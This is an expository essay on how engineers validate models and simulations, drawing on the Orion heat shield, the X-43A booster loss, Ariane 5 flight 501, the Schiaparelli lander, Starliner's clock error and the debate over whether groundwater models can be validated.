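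The safe landing alone is weak evidence against Camarda, because a shield with a one-in-twenty chance of failing would probably have brought the crew home too. The drop from over 100 sites to nine is much better evidence, because NASA's explanation implied before the flight that there would be a drop. It supports the claim that trapped gas was the main cause and that a steeper entry would reduce the damage, but it doesn't show that NASA can predict individual cracks, which was closer to Camarda's complaint. From Artemis III onwards, NASA is switching to more permeable Avcoat, which should prevent the char loss and restore most of the lost range.

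### Is a test rig only another model?

Both cases raise the question of whether a physical test deserves more trust than a computer simulation, which philosophers of science have debated since the early 2000s. Engineers and regulators tend to trust the physical test more. But a wind tunnel test of a 25 cm Shuttle model is also a simplified representation of the Shuttle in flight, and it may deserve no more trust than a program.

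Francesco Guala, in *Models, Simulations, and Experiments* (2002), defended the distinction between experiments and simulations. He argued that the same material causes are at work in an experiment and in the system under study, whereas a simulation resembles its target only in form. Mary Morgan, in *Experiments versus Models* (2005), concluded from this that experiments support stronger inferences about the world and can produce results that no existing theory explains. A model can also surprise its maker, but only with consequences of what the maker put into it.

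Wendy Parker (2009) replied in *Does Matter Really Matter?* that shared material is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify an inference from one system to another. The inference is justified when the systems are similar in the respects relevant to the question, which are sometimes material and sometimes formal. Her example is weather forecasting, where a computer simulation gives better grounds for predicting tomorrow's weather than a small laboratory model containing real air and water. She also pointed out that running a program is itself an experiment on a physical object, the computer. In both simulations and laboratory experiments, the hard part is drawing conclusions about the target from the object studied.

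The Shuttle case supports Parker. The effect did not appear in wind tunnels filled with air, the same gas as the atmosphere, but it did appear in a tunnel filled with tetrafluoromethane and in a computer simulation. A defender of Guala's view could fairly answer that cool air and dissociated air are physically different materials. But that answer requires already knowing that dissociation matters to the pitching moment. Deciding whether two materials are the same therefore depends on a judgement of relevant similarity, which is Parker's position.

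The Orion case is less one-sided. The blocks tested before Artemis I were real Avcoat, but they gave misleading results because the heating differed from that in flight. Still, the blocks had the material's low permeability in every test, whether or not anyone had thought about it, and they cracked once the arc jet reproduced the flight conditions. A computer model in which gas always escapes through the char would never predict cracking from trapped gas, whatever heating the engineers gave it, until someone suspected the problem and added it to the equations.

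So Morgan is right that physical tests have an advantage, because real material can reveal physics that nobody has thought of, provided the test creates the conditions in which it appears. Parker's account is compatible with this, since using the same material is often the easiest way to match unknown properties. But it gives no reason to trust a test whose heating, speed or gas differs from service conditions in a way that nobody has examined.

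The same applies to a full-scale flight. Artemis I tested the real shield in the real atmosphere, but Artemis II was to enter more steeply. To use the first flight as evidence for the second, NASA had to argue from the arc-jet tests and its account of the gas that the steeper path would make the cracking less severe.

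## Uncertain parameters and overestimated safety margins

Engineers rarely know the exact values of a model's parameters, such as the permeability of Orion's heat shield. Even when the equations are right, wrong values can mislead engineers as badly as a model-form error. In June 2001 NASA lost a rocket and the experimental aircraft on its nose because NASA's models overstated how stable the rocket would be.

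### Random variation and ignorance

In the car example, friction varies randomly from road to road and day to day, which is called aleatory uncertainty. The delay before the brakes act may be fixed for a particular car but unmeasured. This ignorance of a fixed value is called epistemic uncertainty. Measurement can remove epistemic uncertainty, but it can only describe random variation more accurately.

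Engineers often study the effect of both with a Monte Carlo analysis. They give each uncertain parameter a range. A program then draws a random value for each one, runs the simulation and records whether the design met its requirement. After thousands of these dispersion runs, the share that failed is an estimate of the probability of failure.

Suppose the engineers believe that friction lies between 0.7 and 0.9, with every value equally likely, and keep the delay at 0.5 s. The car needs a friction of about 0.68 to stop within 40 m, so no run fails, whether the program makes a hundred runs or a million. If friction on real roads is instead spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9, more than a quarter of the stops are too long. Extra runs give a more precise answer for the chosen range, but they cannot correct an error in that range.

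Varying parameters together can reveal failures that varying them one at a time misses. With friction fixed at 0.8, no delay between 0.4 and 0.6 s causes a failure, and with the delay fixed at 0.5 s, no friction value between 0.7 and 0.9 does. When the program draws both from these ranges, about 2% of the runs fail, all with low friction and a long delay.

The meaning of the 2% failure rate depends on why the delay is uncertain. If the delay varies randomly from one stop to the next, about one stop in fifty is too long. If each car has its own fixed delay, the 2% is an average over cars, and no single car may have that failure rate. A car with a delay of 0.5 s always stops in time, while one with a delay of 0.6 s fails 14% of the time. In that case, measuring a car's delay once would show the engineers which kind they have.

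Baumann, Bahm and colleagues (2007) describe a much larger study in *The X-43A Six Degree of Freedom Monte Carlo Analysis*. The X-43A was an unmanned aircraft 3.7 m long, built to test a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it faster than sound. NASA's engineers varied 286 parameters, including the aircraft's weight, the wind and the engine's behaviour. The program redrew the random noise in the air-pressure readings at every time step, but it drew the engine's performance only once per run, because an engine weaker than expected stays weak for the whole flight.

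The engineers stopped at 1,600 runs, when the averages and extremes had levelled off. This showed they had sampled the ranges thoroughly, but the ranges themselves came from measurement errors, the spread of test results or engineering judgement. The team that built a model generally also estimated its uncertainty, so a team overconfident about its model could easily be overconfident about the ranges as well.

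### Gain and gain margin

That analysis covered only what happened after the aircraft separated from its booster rocket. On the first flight, the booster lost control long before then.

The booster steered with three movable fins at its tail, a vertical rudder and two horizontal elevons. An autopilot measured the vehicle's motion and commanded the fins to oppose any unwanted roll. The gain of this feedback is the size of the correction for a given error. The vehicle wanders off course if the gain is too low and overcorrects if it is too high.

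High gain is dangerous because corrections arrive late. The sensors, the computer and the fin motors each take a little time, so the fins respond to the vehicle's roll a moment earlier. The delay hardly matters when the vehicle rolls slowly, but in a fast oscillation the correction can arrive half a cycle late, when the vehicle is already swinging back, and push it further in the direction it is going.

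Suppose each 10 degrees of swing produces a late push worth 4 degrees. That push produces another worth 1.6 degrees, and the oscillation dies out. If the late push is instead worth 11 degrees, the next is worth 12.1 degrees, and the oscillation grows until something breaks.

The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before the oscillation kept itself going. In the first case it is 10/4, or 2.5. Engineers state it in decibels (dB), where

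factor = 10^(dB/20)

A margin of 8 dB is a factor of about 2.5, 6 dB is 2.0, and 2 dB is about 1.26. At 0 dB no margin is left, and a negative margin means the vehicle is unstable.

The gain depends on the autopilot's settings, how far the fins actually turn, how much force the air exerts per degree of turn, and how easily the vehicle rolls. Before a first flight, engineers take the last three from models, so the gain margin is a prediction.

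### The loss of the first X-43A

The booster was a modified first stage of Pegasus, an Orbital Sciences Corporation rocket that is normally released from an aircraft to launch satellites. From its usual release at 40,000 ft (12 km) and Mach 0.8, it would have taken the X-43A to about Mach 10, but the first test was planned for Mach 7. The engineers considered removing some propellant but decided that this added too much risk. Instead, they chose to release the booster at about 24,000 ft and Mach 0.5, so that it would use up the extra energy in denser air.

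This changed the loads on the fins. The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003) gives the dynamic pressure near Mach 1 as 650 pounds per square foot (31 kPa), compared with about 300 (14 kPa) on a typical Pegasus flight. The force on a fin at a given angle is roughly proportional to dynamic pressure, so each degree of fin movement had more than twice its usual effect. With the same autopilot settings, that alone would reduce the margin by nearly 7 dB. The designers knew the pressure would be higher, and their analysis still predicted a roll margin of 8 dB, above the required 6 dB.

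On 2 June 2001 a B-52 released the booster and the X-43A over the Pacific off California. The rocket motor ignited 5.2 seconds later, and at 8 seconds the vehicle began to pitch up as planned. At 11.5 seconds it started to roll from side to side at 2.5 Hz, and each swing was larger than the last.

Before the fourth swing was complete, the rudder actuator reached its current limit and stalled, because the air was pushing on the rudder harder than the motor could. The vehicle slewed more than 8 degrees sideways. The right elevon broke off at about 13.5 seconds, followed by the other fins and the wing. The range safety officer destroyed the booster at 48.6 seconds.

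### The errors in the models

The investigators left the wreckage under about 1,200 ft of water and worked from flight data, ground tests and models. They examined 613 possible faults and judged that eleven had contributed directly to the loss. The preflight analysis had predicted neither the growing oscillation nor the stalled rudder.

One group of errors concerned the fin actuators. Peebles explains in *The X-43 Fin Actuation System Problem* that the fins and their linkages were more flexible, or compliant, than the model inherited from Pegasus assumed. Air loads bent these parts, which increased the angle at which the fins met the air and made the booster roll more strongly than the autopilot commanded. The position sensor could not detect the bending where it occurred, so the control system could not correct for it. The control system's delay was also longer than the model predicted.

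The aerodynamic model was also wrong. Engineers had made a mistake entering wind tunnel data into it, and they had misinterpreted some results because they had too few of them. The original tests set the fins at 0, 5 and 10 degrees, and the engineers assumed that roll changed linearly between those angles. For example, if a fin produces 10 units of roll at 5 degrees, the predicted roll at 2.5 degrees is 5 units. If the real figure is 7, the gain for small corrections is 40% higher than predicted. After the accident, engineers tested a new model at steps of 2.5 degrees and found that the relationship was not linear.

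The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board also found that external thermal protection had changed the vehicle's shape, and that the aerodynamic model did not include this change. Errors in the vehicle's mass properties, such as its weight distribution, mattered less. The engineers had varied the aerodynamic, actuator and control system parameters too little in their preflight analysis.

### Reconstructing the loss

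The investigators corrected the models one part at a time and recalculated the roll margin.

| Analysis | Roll gain margin | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 6 dB | 2.0 | |
| Preflight models | 8 dB | 2.5 | stable |
| Corrected models, best estimates of the parameters | under 2 dB | under 1.26 | barely stable |
| Corrected models with parameter uncertainty | | | loss of control, as in flight |

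The corrected models alone did not explain the accident, since a vehicle with a margin of just under 2 dB should still have flown. The simulation reproduced the loss only when the investigators included every modelling error and let the parameters vary within their uncertainties. The board concluded that no single factor had caused the accident.

An analyst who can adjust many parameters has a good chance of finding a combination that fits a known failure, but in this case new physical tests supported the main corrections, including the flexible linkages and the curved roll data. The explanation may still be incomplete. Peebles puts the margin at about −4 dB, a gain nearly 1.6 times the stable limit, and reports that about 2 dB remained unexplained after the analysis. NASA (2003) withheld two chapters of the mishap report, partly because of export controls, and the public chapters list the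 errors without giving the size of each.

Moderate errors can combine to cause a loss of this size. Suppose four separate errors each make the gain 20% higher than predicted. Any one of them would reduce a margin of 2.5 to about 2.1. Together they multiply the gain by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, which reduces the margin to about 1.2 (1.6 dB). The vehicle is still stable, but one more error of 25% would make it unstable.

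A required margin of 6 dB allows for a gain twice as high as predicted, which is generous if some errors cancel out. On this booster, too many errors raised the gain, and this was not apparent from the 8 dB margin in the preflight analysis. Wider parameter ranges might have produced some failed runs before the flight, but only if they had included the true values.

### Trusting a successful rocket

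Some of the faulty models came with Pegasus and others were specific to the modified booster. Peebles's *Learning from Experience* describes the booster's history alongside that of stage separation, when the aircraft leaves the rocket. Nobody had separated two such shapes at so high a dynamic pressure, so the project studied the problem with several wind tunnels, airflow simulations, Monte Carlo runs and a ground test using a real X-43A. For the booster, the engineers relied on existing Pegasus data and an existing wind tunnel model with the X-43A's shape added to its nose. The limited tests showed no problem.

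With hindsight, Peebles thinks the booster needed a complete design review. Using the existing booster was still partly reasonable, because a new rocket would have cost more and had no flight record. The mistake was to treat the flight record as evidence for the models. A rocket with a gain margin of 1.3 and one with a margin of 2.5 can both reach orbit, so engineers cannot tell from successful launches which margin their rocket has.

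A Pegasus launch in March 1999 had also been a warning. The rocket, carrying NASA's WIRE satellite, began to roll as it passed through the speed of sound, then yawed and pitched, but it recovered and reached the correct orbit. Engineers revised the autopilot and the models, and later Pegasus flights succeeded. According to Peebles, oscillations on earlier launches had stopped after a cycle or two because the rocket soon became supersonic, which reduced the loads on the fins. The X-43A's booster started more slowly in denser air and stayed near the speed of sound for longer, so its flight was outside the validation domain of the Pegasus models.

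### What changed before the 2004 flight

NASA changed the flight path as well as the models. Marshall, Corpening and Sherrill, in *A Chief Engineer's View of the NASA X-43A Scramjet Flight Test*, report that the project removed about 1,500 kg of propellant, an option it had rejected before the first flight, so that the booster could start from the usual 40,000 ft and Mach 0.8 and still deliver the aircraft at about Mach 7. Engineers ran eleven new series of wind tunnel tests during the investigation and the preparations for the second flight, and used the results to update the models.

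The team also added a second motor to each fin actuator, which raised its torque from 1,850 to over 3,000 foot-pounds. The new electronics then failed in ground tests, and fixing them delayed the flight by about six months. In February 2004, SpaceNews reported that a rudder actuator had slammed into its mechanical stop while engineers were preparing a test, and the team had to replace the actuator. The team planned to use the delay to retune the autopilot to the latest test data.

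Reubush, Nguyen and Rausch describe new Monte Carlo runs with deliberately cautious parameter ranges in *Review of X-43A Return to Flight Activities and Current Status*. NASA also built its own simulation of the boost phase, which agreed closely with Orbital's. A second simulation is a good way to catch a mistake in entering wind tunnel data, which was one of the errors in 2001, but it offers little protection against faulty data if both simulations use them.

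On 27 March 2004 the booster released the second X-43A at Mach 6.95 and 94,069 ft, within 140 ft of the planned altitude, and the scramjet accelerated the aircraft. NASA had returned the booster to conditions closer to those in which Pegasus had already flown. Peebles concludes that the original actuators would have been strong enough, because the standard launch kept the dynamic pressure down. The success is therefore weak evidence that the corrected models would have been right at 650 pounds per square foot.

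In the flight, several measurements of the aircraft itself fell outside the Monte Carlo predictions. After separation, the X-43A took longer than predicted to reach its test angle. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to a probable error in the pitching moment, for which the separation model had no adequate uncertainty range. When the engine's inlet door opened, the nose went up, although the simulation had predicted it would go down.

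The control system coped with these surprises. Baumann and colleagues credit the cautious ranges and the tests beyond them, but they warn that ranges believed to be conservative can give "a false sense of security". Before the third flight, which reached nearly Mach 10 in November 2004, the engineers widened the uncertainties in the engine data. This time the motion when the door opened fell within the predicted range. The simulation's best estimate was still that the nose would go down, but it went up again.

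## Components and conditions left out of the simulation

Widening the ranges helped on the third X-43A flight because the engine data were already in the simulation. Engineers cannot widen the range of something they left out, such as the trailer that added about 13 m to the car's stopping distance. Three space missions between 1996 and 2019 went wrong because of a part or a condition that engineers had left out of their simulated tests.

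### What is real in a simulated test

A company developing the braking computer for the stopping car might start by modeling everything, including the braking logic. Later, in software-in-the-loop testing, engineers run the actual control code, usually on an ordinary computer, while another program simulates the car and the road. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they connect the actual braking computer to a simulator that sends it the electrical signals it would receive on the road.

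| Test | Control code | Control computer | Sensors | Car and road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with models only | model | model | model | model |
| Software-in-the-loop | real | stand-in | model | model |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | real | real | real or model | model |
| Road test | real | real | real | real |

Both kinds of in-the-loop test usually run as a closed loop. The code commands the brakes, the simulated car slows down, the simulated sensors report the lower speed, and the code responds. In an open-loop test, engineers send in a prepared signal and look at the output, which has no effect on the next input. That is enough to check the wiring and confirm that messages arrive.

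When a part is scarce, expensive or hard to operate in a laboratory, engineers often replace it with an emulator, which is a program or device that imitates the part's behaviour. An emulator reproduces only the behaviour that its makers knew about and chose to include.

Even a test with real parts covers only the conditions engineers choose. A real braking computer on a test bench, for example, receives only the speeds, loads and faults that engineers send it.

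### A real unit and a real trajectory that never met

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, about 39 seconds after its main engine ignited. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's motion and calculates its orientation and velocity. The rocket carried an active unit and a reserve with identical hardware and software. Their design was almost the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

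Before launch, the unit aligns itself by working out which way is down and which way is north. On Ariane 4, the alignment kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. The team had used the feature once, in 1989. It served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

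One of the function's results, the horizontal bias, depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the bias grew in proportion to velocity, a value of 10,000 on Ariane 4 would become 50,000 on Ariane 5.

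The conversion failed in the reserve unit 36.7 seconds after ignition, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any software error. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later and sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer. The computer processed the pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the air tore it apart.

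The backup unit did not help because the designers had planned for random hardware faults, which rarely affect both units at once. A design error, however, affects both in the same way.

The programmers had looked for conversions that might fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and left the other three unprotected because they thought those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

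Ariane 5's inertial units went through rigorous environmental testing, but nobody tested them under the rocket's countdown and flight conditions. The project ran many closed-loop simulations of the whole flight, which followed the Ariane 5 trajectory and included many pieces of real equipment, but software modules replaced the two inertial units. Outside the environmental testing, the project used the real units only in open-loop tests of wiring and messages.

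Engineers originally planned to include the real units. They could have put each one on a rotating table and simulated only the accelerometer signals, or kept it still and simulated the gyroscope signals as well. They chose the second method, which was cheaper, and then dropped it in 1992. Either method would have run the unit's complete software. About 30 seconds after the simulated lift-off, both units would have shut down and the simulated rocket would have swerved off course.

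The board was sure that testing the unit with simulated flight signals would have exposed the failure, and said more cautiously that the system test could have done so. After the accident, investigators reproduced the whole sequence by running the unit's software on a computer with the recorded trajectory. A software-in-the-loop test, with no rotating table or flight hardware, would therefore probably have been enough.

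### A lander that calculated a negative altitude

Schiaparelli was a lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars to practise for a later mission. It crashed on 19 October 2016 at about 150 m/s. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, summarises the inquiry that he chaired as ESA's inspector general.

The lander used gyroscopes to measure how fast it was turning, and its software added up the turning to track which way it pointed. When the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the lander began to swing back and forth about 2.5 times a second, and on one axis it turned faster than the gyroscopes could measure. The measuring unit flagged the reading as saturated, meaning stuck at its maximum. While the flag was set, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at that maximum rate. Because it was actually swinging, the calculated orientation ended up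 wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

The engineers had believed the flag lasted 15 milliseconds. If the maximum rate were 180 degrees a second, the error added in that time would be less than 3 degrees. An error of 165 degrees would take more than nine-tenths of a second to build up.

The lander's radar measured the distance R to the ground along the lander's own axis. To turn this into an altitude h, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's tilt from the vertical, θ:

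h = R cos θ

For a distance of 3.7 km and a true tilt near zero, the altitude is 3.7 km. With θ at 165 degrees, the formula gives −3.6 km, which would put the lander underground.

The software detected that the radar and the gyroscopes disagreed, but the designers had considered only radar faults as a cause of such a disagreement. The lander could not land without its radar, so after five seconds the software accepted the radar data and combined them with the wrong orientation. This gave a negative altitude, which is below any threshold, so the lander released its parachute, fired its thrusters for 3 seconds and switched them off. It then fell freely from about 3.7 km.

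The engineers had relied on Monte Carlo runs of one simulator to show that the lander could land. The simulator's parachute model left out the rapid changes in the canopy's area at supersonic speed. It also assumed that the parachute's position as it inflated depended on which way the lander pointed when it fired the parachute, although NASA's experience showed no such link. As a result, the simulated lander swung much more gently than the real one. One preflight run still had it rotating at more than 150 degrees a second, and Tolker-Nielsen faults the engineers for leaving too little margin above that rate.

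The laboratory test bench contained a real measuring unit, but engineers could not make it sense simulated motion, so they used it only to check wiring and the direction of its signals. The flight simulations used a mathematical model of the unit, written by the lander's main contractor rather than the unit's supplier. Nobody measured how long the flag lasted when the unit arrived, or tested how the unit behaved when saturated.

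Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, and that the other root causes, including the poor parachute model, would then probably never have been discovered.

### A mission tested in pieces

Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, made its first flight to orbit on 20 December 2019, without a crew, on a United Launch Alliance (ULA) Atlas 5 rocket. According to NASA, the capsule set its clock from the rocket's before the final part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct time for launch. SpaceNews reported that the capsule's clock was 11 hours off. After separation, the capsule should have fired its engines to reach a stable orbit, but it did not because, according to its clock, the time to do so had passed many hours earlier. Ground controllers had to command the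 burn over an unreliable radio link. By then the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station, and it landed two days after launch.

Boeing and ULA's joint software simulation stopped when the Starliner capsule separated from the rocket. John Mulholland, who managed the programme at Boeing, said that running it "a number of minutes longer" would have revealed the problem. Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* reports his explanation that a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours of computer time, so the team divided the mission into chunks and tested each one.

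Testing a mission in chunks leaves the transitions between them untested. A test that begins after separation starts from values the engineers supply, including the time on the clock. If they supply the correct time, the capsule fires its engines and the test passes. The launch test also passes, because nothing during the launch depends on the capsule's clock. The error appears only when a test carries the clock reading from one chunk into the next.

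Testing the real vehicles together in a launch rehearsal, which had to end before lift-off, didn't reveal the error either. ULA's *OFT* (2019) describes how the companies put the rocket and capsule on the launch pad two weeks before the flight, fuelled the rocket and rehearsed launch day.

While Starliner was in orbit, Boeing searched its software for other mistakes and found one that could have destroyed the capsule. Before re-entry, Starliner discards its service module, which contains most of its engines. The module's propulsion controller needs one map of its thrusters and valves while the module is attached to the capsule and another after they separate. The documents describing how the controller connects to the rest of the spacecraft listed only the first. With the wrong map, the module could have hit the capsule and damaged its heat shield.

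Boeing had tested this part of the software with an emulator of the controller, because the real one was in New Mexico for test-firings of the thrusters. The emulator also lacked the correct map, so the test passed. The real controller was back in the laboratory by the time of the flight, and engineers reran the separation sequence with it, found the error and sent corrected software to the capsule about three hours before landing. This is unusually good evidence for testing with real parts, since the same company tested the same sequence both ways, although the engineers already suspected a mistake the second time.

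### When the simulator repeats the designer's assumption

Schiaparelli's engineers believed that the saturation flag lasted 15 milliseconds, and they used the same belief in designing the software and in simulating the unit. On Ariane 5, the project trusted the inertial unit because it had worked on Ariane 4, and that trust was also a reason to leave it out of the system test. In each case the simulation could not expose the assumption because the simulation depended on it. More runs do not help, as Bayes' rule shows. Let A be the assumption that the flag lasts 15 milliseconds:

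P(A | pass) = P(pass | A) P(A) / [P(pass | A) P(A) + P(pass | not A) P(not A)]

Suppose the engineers start out 90% sure of A. The simulator uses 15 milliseconds whatever the real unit does, so a simulated landing is just as likely to pass when A is false as when it is true. The engineers are therefore still 90% sure after one successful run or ten thousand. Now suppose they time the flag on the real unit, with a method that always confirms a true value and wrongly confirms a false one 10% of the time. If the test confirms 15 milliseconds, they can be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 99%, sure. If it doesn't, they know A is false.

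Teams can also copy a mistake from each other. Schiaparelli's main contractor gave its software subcontractor a model of the navigation calculations that contained a sign error, and the subcontractor reproduced the error in the flight code. Comparing the code with the model, or even proving mathematically that they matched, would not have revealed the error. Tests later showed that the lander would have crashed even with the correct sign, because a large error in either direction would have been fatal.

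Starliner's clock fits this account less well. The joint test included the faulty software and the real sequence of events, and it would have exposed the error if it had run longer. Mulholland said the team had not recognised how much depended on the clock. The shared assumption here was about which parts of the mission could affect each other, and the engineers used it to decide where to cut the test.

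### Can a test include everything?

In 1992, Ariane 5's engineers gave four reasons for leaving the inertial units out of the simulation tests. The units should already have passed their own qualification tests, and the laboratory's test signals were not precise enough to check the rocket's navigation. A model could simulate the units' failures, but the real units could not. The units also worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulator in steps of 6, which made them harder to connect. The inquiry board accepted these reasons as technically valid but still considered the decision a risk, because a system test also has to show that the parts work together in their new use.

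Checking whether the rocket reaches the right orbit requires precise signals, but less precise ones could still have exposed the overflow. For example, if the correct horizontal bias were 50,000, test signals that made it 30% too low would still have produced 35,000, above the limit of 32,767. The board preferred a less accurate simulation with the real unit to a more accurate one without it, since guidance precision could be checked separately by calculation.

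Such omissions are easier to see in hindsight. Reviewers on a project of that size deal with thousands of possible problems, as the board acknowledged, and cannot run a full test for each. Mulholland also denied that his team had taken shortcuts. The board's rule is more practical than requiring complete tests. It lets engineers replace a part with a simulator, but only after they check that earlier tests have fully covered what the simulator leaves out. The inertial unit would have failed this check because no earlier test had included the Ariane 5 trajectory.

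The rule is harder to apply to Schiaparelli's parachute. Testing a 12 m parachute at Mach 2 is expensive, and the high-altitude drop test that the project planned and then cancelled would have been too slow to show the supersonic swinging. But measuring how long the saturation flag lasted required only the inertial measurement unit and a way to turn it quickly. That test would have been far cheaper than the parachute test and would probably have saved the lander.

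Engineers can find some omissions without a test. The board wanted suppliers to declare the limits of every mission-critical device. If the unit's documents had stated the largest horizontal velocity it could handle, an engineer could have compared that number with the planned trajectory on paper.

### Independent simulators, real parts and deliberate faults

A simulator built by another team can avoid the first team's assumptions if the second team has its own evidence. After Schiaparelli crashed, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the parachute descent with its own model, and in many runs the lander swung faster than its gyroscopes could measure. The laboratory already knew what had happened, but its model drew on earlier Mars landings and wind tunnel tests that had shown this kind of swinging. Tolker-Nielsen recommended that the laboratory also review the parachute model for ESA's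 next lander, because the designers had developed that model from Schiaparelli's.

Real parts expose mistakes in emulators, but only under conditions that trigger them. Schiaparelli's test bench included a real measuring unit, but nobody could simulate motion for it, and the tests of Ariane's inertial units were too simple to make them fail. The Ariane board therefore asked for tests with as much real equipment as possible and realistic flight data. The joint review of Starliner made similar recommendations. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) reports that 21 of the review's 80 recommendations concerned testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight. According to BGR, that test was to use as much flight hardware as was available.

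Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately feed a system bad data or make part of it fail, has the same weakness if they choose only the faults that the designers expected. Ariane's simulations did include equipment failures, but the programme's designers had random faults in mind, against which an identical backup is a good defence. Schiaparelli's designers considered only radar faults.

Fault injection is more useful when engineers inject a wrong value without asking how it could arise. On Schiaparelli, they could have added an error to the calculated orientation and increased it in steps. With the radar reading 3.7 km, an error of 10 degrees gives a calculated altitude of 3.64 km, and one of 60 degrees gives 1.85 km. Past 90 degrees, the calculated altitude becomes negative and the software releases the parachute. This test would have revealed the danger without a better parachute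 model or any knowledge of the flag. Tolker-Nielsen recommended a similar test for the next lander, in which engineers would apply a simple oscillating force to the parachute line and vary its size and direction to find the worst cases. He also wanted the software to reject a negative altitude.

In 2021, Boeing and NASA ran a five-day, end-to-end simulation of Starliner's next uncrewed mission, mostly in Boeing's software laboratory in Houston, according to Space Daily's *Starliner completes full space station mission simulation* (2021). This was the right remedy for the errors of 2019, but Starliner's later problems were mainly in its hardware. Aerospace America reports that stuck valves delayed the second uncrewed flight and that three of the service module's thrusters failed during it.

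Thrusters had problems again on the first flight with a crew, in 2024, so engineers tested one on the ground. A Teflon seal in it had swollen and partly blocked the flow of propellant. NASA's Steve Stich said in The Space Review that "we can't totally prove with certainty" that the ground tests had replicated what was happening in space.

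## What validation establishes, and for which conditions

When Steve Stich said that ground tests could not prove what was happening in space, he was talking about one thruster on one spacecraft. Some earth scientists go further and argue that agreement with measurements never shows that a model is true, so nobody should call a model validated. Engineers disagree, partly over what "validated" means. In January 2003, NASA and its contractors had to decide how far to trust a formula that had a good record in small tests and now predicted dangerous damage to a spacecraft in orbit.

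### The argument that models cannot be validated

In the early 1990s, US agencies used computer models to predict whether buried nuclear waste would contaminate groundwater, for example at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Researchers often described such models as verified or validated. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argued that verifying or validating a model of a natural system is impossible. The paper used "verify" in its everyday sense of showing that something is true, which is much stronger than checking a program's arithmetic.

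Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics or logic, where nothing outside the stated terms can affect the result. Oreskes and colleagues contrast such systems with an ordinary promise to stay home and write if it rains. If it rains and the writer goes out because of a death in the family, the promise was not a lie, but it left out circumstances that mattered.

A groundwater model simplifies the real system in several ways. Geologists measure how easily water passes through small volumes of rock, but the model needs a value for blocks that may be kilometres across. Its equations average the flow over many pores and lose the detail inside them. The measurements also rest on assumptions, such as chemical equilibrium between a rock's minerals and the water.

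If a model disagrees with measurements, the fault may lie in the main theory or in any of these supporting assumptions. If it agrees, there is a different difficulty, because other models may agree equally well. Take the water table between two parallel rivers a distance L apart. If rain soaks in at a rate R and the ground passes water with an ease T (its transmissivity), the water table halfway between the rivers stands above river level by

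H = RL²/(8T)

If two rivers are 2,000 m apart, recharge from rain is 1 mm a day and the ground's transmissivity is 100 m² a day, the water table midway between the rivers stands 5 m above them. Doubling both recharge and transmissivity gives the same water level at every point between the rivers, so a modeller who has only water levels can't tell the two versions apart. But twice as much water flows through the ground in the second version, so a pollutant carried by it reaches the river in half the time.

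Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) had already made this point about calibration in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, using three real cases: an aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico and a valley in California. They called validation "a futile objective" but considered models valuable tools.

Errors can also cancel, as they did for the car when overestimated friction offset the error from half-second steps. Oreskes and colleagues add that modellers often cannot tell when this has happened.

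Modellers commonly calibrate a model on half the data and check it on the other half, to guard against a fit that arises by chance. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually fails the check and the modellers adjust it again, so the second half of the data becomes part of the calibration. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy", meaning that the model fits because the modellers kept adjusting it until it did.

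Even a match on fresh data does not prove that a model is true. A true model would match the data, but a false one might too, so inferring truth from a match is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that measurements can confirm a model only by degrees. More agreement, and more varied agreement, makes it more probable that the model is sound. They see models as mainly useful for helping scientists think about a system.

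### Truth and adequacy

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found a confused literature in which some authors called validation essential, others called it impossible, and others held that a model could only be invalidated. The hydrogeologist Ghislain de Marsily and colleagues had replied to Konikow and Bredehoeft in 1992 that testing groundwater models was essential. Andréassian (2023), in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, summarizes their view that validation cannot guarantee perfection but justifies more confidence in a model and helps hydrogeologists do their best work. They also thought it excessive to give up thorough testing because of the philosopher Karl Popper's view that tests can refute a theory but never prove it.

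Engineers also reply that they do not claim their models are true. For them, validating a model means judging that it is accurate enough for a stated use. For the car, the claim might be that the predicted stopping distance is within 2 m of the real one on dry asphalt at 10 to 25 m/s. That claim can hold even if the model is known to be false. Newton's laws of motion, for example, fail near the speed of light but are accurate enough for designing brakes.

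This answers much of the argument. If two models agree on the quantity of interest throughout the conditions of use, they are equally good for that use, whichever is true. The objection about affirming the consequent also applies to every empirical claim, including the claim that a steel bar will hold a load that a thousand identical bars have held, so it gives no special reason to distrust simulations.

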